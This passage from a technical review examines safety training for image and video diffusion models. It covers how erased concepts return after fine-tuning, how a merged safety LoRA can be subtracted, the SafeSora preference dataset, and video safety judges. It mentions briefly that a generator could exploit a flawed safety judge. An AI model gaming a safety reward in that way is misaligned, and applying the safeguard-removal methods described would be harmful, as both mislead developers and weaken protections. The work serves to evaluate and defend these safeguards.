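SHACE also held up under two fine-tuning methods that played no part in choosing the heads. Its rate for guns was 0.04 after each, compared with 0.14 and 0.12 for ResAlign. But the evidence that stable heads are the right ones to freeze is mixed:

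| Heads frozen during erasure | Guns, before | Guns, after DreamBooth | UDA, before | UDA, after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 30 most stable | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 30 random | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 30 least stable | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Freezing any 30 heads prevented most of the return on ordinary prompts. Freezing the stable heads gave much better results on UDA, mostly because those models started out safer. The rate for those models rose by 0.06, compared with 0.08 for random heads and 0.10 for the least stable ones. Li and colleagues' explanation may be right, but simply leaving part of the attention layers unchanged seems to account for much of the benefit.

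DUO might have some of the same protection, because SHACE chooses its 30 heads from the cross-attention layers and DUO leaves those layers untrained. Neither team tested this.

Another defense changes the fine-tuning instead of the erasure. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) start with a model from which a concept has already been erased. They use prompts visually close to that concept to identify the weight changes most likely to restore it, then project each fine-tuning update to avoid those changes. This suits a company that fine-tunes its own models, but it offers little protection for published weights because users can fine-tune them without the projection.

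Deliberate relearning is harder to prevent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE can't guarantee protection when someone trains the model on images of the erased concept, and they call this a general limitation of erasing concepts from weights. *GIFT* (2025) is designed to make diffusion models resistant to malicious fine-tuning while retaining safe concepts.

### Whether merging AlignGuard's LoRA makes safety hard to undo

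Liu and colleagues claim that merging AlignGuard's LoRA into the model makes its safety training hard to undo, but they report no test of this. The claim is partly true, because a user who has only the merged weights can't separate out the LoRA's update $BA$. But anyone who also has the LoRA can subtract the update exactly. The original weights of the models that Liu and colleagues used are also public, so a user can load those instead. Merging therefore helps most when a developer releases a new model only in its safety-trained form and keeps both the original weights and the LoRA private.

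Even then, fine-tuning could weaken the protection without anyone removing $BA$. AlignGuard's small, rank-4 update might be easy to disturb, but size alone doesn't determine how well an update withstands fine-tuning. UCE also changes only a small part of the model, and it was among the more durable methods in Alam and colleagues' tests.

The tests used for erasure could settle the question for harmless fine-tuning:

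1. Merge AlignGuard's LoRA into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL.
2. Fine-tune copies on harmless data with Alam and colleagues' three methods, and teach other copies a new subject from a few photographs. Do the same with the untreated model and with models erased by ESD and RECE.
3. Measure IP before, during and after fine-tuning, on I2P and on adversarial prompts. Repeat each run with several random seeds, and have people label a sample of the images.

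A simple measure of durability is the share of the original safety gain that disappears:

$$\text{Share lost} = \frac{\text{IP}_{\text{after}} - \text{IP}_{\text{before}}}{\text{IP}_{\text{untreated}} - \text{IP}_{\text{before}}}$$

AlignGuard's IP on I2P is 0.11, and the untreated model's is 0.36. If fine-tuning hypothetically raised AlignGuard's IP to 0.21, AlignGuard would lose $0.10 / 0.25 = 40\%$ of its safety gain. Fine-tuning copies of the untreated model on the same data would show whether the data itself raises or lowers IP.

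Testing deliberate relearning requires a different comparison, between a model trained to avoid a concept and one trained without it. Researchers could use a harmless concept, such as parachutes, so that nobody has to create harmful images. They would use preference training to stop one model from drawing parachutes, and train another from scratch without any pictures of them. They would then measure how much more training each model needs to draw parachutes well. If the first model needs far less, preference training mostly hid the concept instead of removing it.

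## Preference data for safe text-to-video generation

Most text-to-video models are also diffusion models, so preference losses and reinforcement learning can train them too. Preference data is harder to collect for video than for images, because a harmful action may not be recognizable from any single frame, and clips take longer to generate and judge.

Suppose a clip shows one man knocking another to a kitchen floor. Played backwards, the same frames might look like one man helping the other up. A safety judge that scores each frame $f_t$ separately and keeps the worst score computes

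$$s(V) = \max_t\, s(f_t)$$

which is the same for any order of the frames. As a reward, it can't teach a model to prefer the helping hand to the blow. People do notice the difference. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, showed clips to 110 people, who blocked 70.6% of the harmful ones but only 16.0% of the same clips with their frames shuffled. The first frame can be equally uninformative. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gives the example of hands beside a knife, which could begin a cooking video or a video of self-harm.

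### How SafeSora gathered prompts and videos

In *SafeSora*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) released what they believe is the first dataset of human preferences for text-to-video generation. It has 14,711 prompts. The researchers took 6,552 prompts written by users of video generators from four Discord channels and VidProM, a public collection of video prompts. They produced the other 8,159 by rewriting image prompts or writing new ones on chosen themes. GPT-4 classified 48.61% of all the prompts as ones that might lead to harmful videos.

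The videos came from three commercial services (Pika, FullJourney and Mootion) and two open models (VideoCrafter2 and Hotshot-XL). The paper's abstract gives the number of generators as four, but its main text and the PKU-Alignment Team's project page describe five. For 42.30% of the videos, a language model first added detail to the prompt. In total, the videos formed 57,333 prompt-video pairs.

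Annotators checked each prompt-video pair for 12 kinds of harm, including sexual content, violence, animal abuse, crime, terrorism and racial discrimination. They judged the video together with its prompt. For example, a man holding a syringe in a video could be a doctor, but the video counts as substance abuse if the prompt asks for a man injecting drugs. They gave at least one harm label to 23.71% of the pairs, or about 13,600.

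That share is low for a dataset in which almost half the prompts are potentially harmful. One reason is that the generators were weak. When Dai and colleagues gave 300 harmful prompts to four open models, most of the harmless videos resulted from the model failing to follow the prompt. A safety judge trained on such videos might learn to associate garbled motion with safety, and a generator could exploit that.

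### Why helpfulness and harmlessness have separate labels

When a prompt asks for something harmful, the video that follows it best is often the most harmful one. An annotator who had to give a single overall preference would have to decide how much safety matters compared with following the prompt, and the label wouldn't reveal that decision. Dai and colleagues therefore asked for two separate preferences, each after some preparatory questions:

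1. Compare two videos for the same prompt on instruction following, correctness (plausible physics and anatomy), informativeness (real movement, not a pan across a still scene) and aesthetics.
2. Choose the more helpful video overall.
3. Mark which of the 12 harms each video contains.
4. Choose the less harmful video overall.

The annotators made 51,691 such comparisons. Nobody told them how to weigh the four aspects of helpfulness, but their overall choice correlated most strongly with instruction following (0.85).

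In an invented example, the prompt is "two men argue in a kitchen with blue tiles, and one knocks the other to the floor". Video A shows the argument, the blow and the fall, though the falling man briefly has three arms. In video B, which is better lit, the men argue and one walks away.

| Judgment | Preferred video |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | A |
| Correctness | B |
| Informativeness | A |
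| Aesthetics | B |
| **Helpfulness overall** | **A** |
| **Harmlessness overall** | **B** (only A has a violence label) |

Suppose models trained on such labels give A a helpfulness reward of 1.2 and a harm cost of 2.0, and give B a reward of 0.4 and a cost of −1.0. A developer can combine them as reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, as T2I-SPO does for images. With $\lambda = 0.2$, A scores higher, at 0.8 to B's 0.6. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowers A's score to 0.2 and raises B's to 0.9, so B is preferred. A film studio and a children's app could therefore use the same labels with different values of $\lambda$.

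On potentially harmful prompts, the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences conflicted in 53.39% of comparisons. Two unrelated choices between two videos would conflict about half the time, so the tendency to conflict is slight, though Dai and colleagues take the figure as confirmation of the tension between the two goals. It is still a good reason to label them separately, because a developer can infer almost nothing about which video is safer from knowing which is more helpful.

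### How reliable the labels are

A separate department reviewed the labels, and Dai and colleagues spot-checked 20% of them. They also marked a comparison invalid if the annotator had called a video with a harm label safer than one without. They do not report how often two annotators agreed.

The annotators were compared with GPT-4o, which could take at most ten images at a time and so received only a few frames from each video. GPT-4o agreed well with the annotators on harm labels, most of which can be decided from a single frame. Agreement on preferences was low and approached chance as the number of frames increased. Because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and was given still frames, the result is weak evidence about current models that accept video.

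Some of the harmlessness preferences probably contain little information. In one of the paper's examples, both videos show a woman and a horse decorated with flowers, and neither has a harm label, but the data still record one as safer. If the compared videos are typical of the dataset, more than half of the comparisons pair two videos without harm labels.

### The reward and cost models

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two videos is more helpful and a cost model to predict which is more harmful. Both use the Bradley-Terry loss and build on Video-LLaVA, a vision-language model for video. Each takes the prompt and eight evenly spaced frames as input, whereas LibraAlign's cost model takes only an image. The researchers trained on 46,463 comparisons and held out 5,228. Training took less than two hours on eight H800 GPUs.

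| Model | Task | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Choose the more helpful video | 65.29% |
| Cost model | Choose the less harmful video | 72.41% |
| Moderation model | Decide whether a video is harmful | 82.94% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on the first two tasks, so the cost model is useful, but it is wrong on more than a quarter of comparisons. Dai and colleagues say that people agree with each other at similar rates in studies of language models. Without an agreement rate for their own annotators, it is unclear how many of the errors come from the model and how many from noisy labels.

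### The first attempts to train on the data

The researchers then used both models for best-of-N training, which generates several outputs, keeps the best and fine-tunes on it. They tried this in two places:

- **The prompt rewriter.** Llama 2 wrote five new versions of each prompt, and VideoCrafter2 made a video from each version and from the original. The rewriter then trained on the text whose video had the best combined score.
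- **The video model.** VideoCrafter2 made several videos from each rewritten prompt. It then trained on the highest-scoring ones, paired with the original prompt.

After training, the videos scored clearly higher on helpfulness but hardly any higher on harmlessness. The reward and cost models that scored the videos had also selected the training examples, which should have made an improvement easier to find.

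One possible reason is that the selection used a combined score, so a helpful but harmful video could be selected. Another is that the video model trained only on the selected videos. Dai and colleagues describe both methods as basic tests of the data, not efficient algorithms. They also found it hard to define a refusal for a video model.

The experiments did not include training a video model directly on the 51,691 comparisons with Diffusion-DPO, so they can't show how well the data would work for that.

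### Newer judges and prompt rewriters

Better judges would help. In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with about 2 billion parameters. Their dataset has 5,421 pairs of videos, 1,496 of which come from SafeSora, an existing preference dataset. People rated each video on 28 criteria in five groups, one of which is safety.

MJ-VIDEO's accuracy on safety preferences was 83.33%, compared with 50% for GPT-4o when ties count as errors. However, the safety scores for the models tested are simple fractions such as 1/6, 1/4 and 5/6, which suggests very few test pairs. If there were 12, the 95% interval for MJ-VIDEO would run from about 55% to 95%. Its lead over GPT-4o was smaller in rating the safety of individual videos, with 87.5% correct against 82.9%. On SafeSora's test comparisons, it predicted the overall preference 64.16% of the time.

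Tong and colleagues used MJ-VIDEO as a reward to fine-tune VideoCrafter2. People rated the fine-tuned model's videos higher for quality and for matching the prompt, but the researchers did not measure whether the videos were safer. A weakness of this reward for safety training is that a small network weights each group of criteria according to the prompt, so safety could count for little. Developers could avoid this by using the safety score separately.

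Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *VPO*, applied DPO to safety in video generation, but they trained the prompt rewriter and left the video model alone. They built two kinds of preference pair:

1. GPT-4o criticizes a rewritten prompt. If the prompt is harmful or inaccurate, GPT-4o corrects it, and the corrected version becomes the preferred one.
2. For prompts that pass this check, the video model generates videos, and an automatic judge of video quality scores them. The prompt with the better video becomes the preferred one.

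Before this, they had fine-tuned the rewriter on good examples. The table shows the share of 500 user requests for which its new prompt was unsafe:

| Training | For CogVideoX-2B | For CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Then DPO on video quality | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Then DPO on both kinds of pair | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% and 2.0% figures represent only two and ten prompts. But when people rated videos from 200 risky prompts, they also found the results less safe after training on video quality alone than after fine-tuning. Developers who train a video system only for quality should therefore retest its safety. A prompt rewriter, like other removable safeguards, suits a hosted service, where users can't remove it.

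### Safety training on current video models

Preference training and reinforcement learning are now common for video models, but mostly for purposes other than safety. For example, the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes PhysHPO, which trains for physically plausible video, and BranchGRPO, which makes reinforcement learning more efficient and stable. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) trains for consistency and prompt match, and recommends content moderation at deployment. Almost no work seems to use either approach to make a current video model's weights safer. The lack of robust reward models for video, which *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes as a fundamental bottleneck, may be part of the reason.

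Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. Dai and colleagues needed about six seconds on eight H800 GPUs to generate a 16-frame video with VideoCrafter2. At that rate, a GRPO group of 16 videos takes 96 seconds, and one pass over 1,000 prompts takes about 27 hours.

Researchers have made more progress with erasure and guidance. Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*, trained a LoRA for HunyuanVideo with pairs of prompts instead of pairs of videos. In each frame, their method finds the region linked to the unwanted content and moves the model's internal features there towards those for a safe prompt. A second term keeps the rest of the scene close to the original. The table gives their results for nudity, where a higher DINO similarity means that more of the original scene remains:

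| Method | Unsafe videos | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | – |
| SAFREE | 26.1% | 0.50 |
| T2VUnlearning | 23.0% | 0.39 |
| ESD | 1.8% | 0.20 |
| FOMO | 19.5% | 0.65 |

ESD removed almost all the nudity but changed the scenes much more. FOMO did better on violence, reducing unsafe videos from 59.0% to 7.8%. It can also remove an action, such as running, by changing only the attention heads whose output varies most between frames, which is a promising approach to harmful content that depends on motion.

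Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, steered video models by adding a safety direction to their internal features during generation, without changing the weights. Across nine open video models, this raised the average share of safe videos on SafeSora prompts from 51% to 74%. When an automatic judge compared visual quality, the steered videos won only 38.9% of the time. Kundu and colleagues say that most open-weight video models have no built-in safety measures, and that the few exceptions, such as HunyuanVideo 1.5, needed extensive safety fine-tuning.

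Evaluation of harm that depends on motion is still underdeveloped. *From Concepts to Interactions* (2026) targets harmful interactions between people and objects, but its main video results are based on counts of unsafe frames. Some newer models also generate sound, which frame-based judges can't evaluate. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) is a safety benchmark for models that generate audio and video together.

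### Human comparisons or machine-made pairs

SafeSora's human comparisons differ in several ways from the machine-made image pairs in CoProV2, AlignGuard's dataset:

| | SafeSora | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 51,691 | 23,690 |
| Source of prompts | 45% from users | Language model |
| Harm categories | 12 | 7 |
| Who picks the preferred sample | Paid annotators | Fixed rule: the safe one wins |
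| Can rank two harmful samples | Yes | No |
| Separate helpfulness label | Yes | No |

Human comparisons cost more than machine-made pairs, though the total may be modest. SafeSora employed 28 full-time annotators at about $8 to $9 an hour. If each comparison took three minutes (a guess), the whole set would take about 2,600 hours and cost $21,000 to $23,000 in wages, excluding the labelling company's fees. Machine-made pairs avoid these wages, and a team can produce more of them whenever it adds a type of harm or changes generators.

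People can also recognize harms that nobody listed in advance, including a harmless-looking video that is offensive when paired with its prompt. But the two videos in a SafeSora comparison may come from different generators and show different people and places. A model trained directly on these comparisons with Diffusion-DPO would also learn from those differences, so the comparisons are better suited to training a judge.

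To make matched pairs for the video model itself, a team could start two videos from the same frame, such as one of two men in a blue-tiled kitchen. The team could prompt for one man to hit the other in the first video and for the men to shake hands in the second. The people and the room would start out the same, so the videos would differ mainly in the action. Annotators could check each pair by watching both videos in full.
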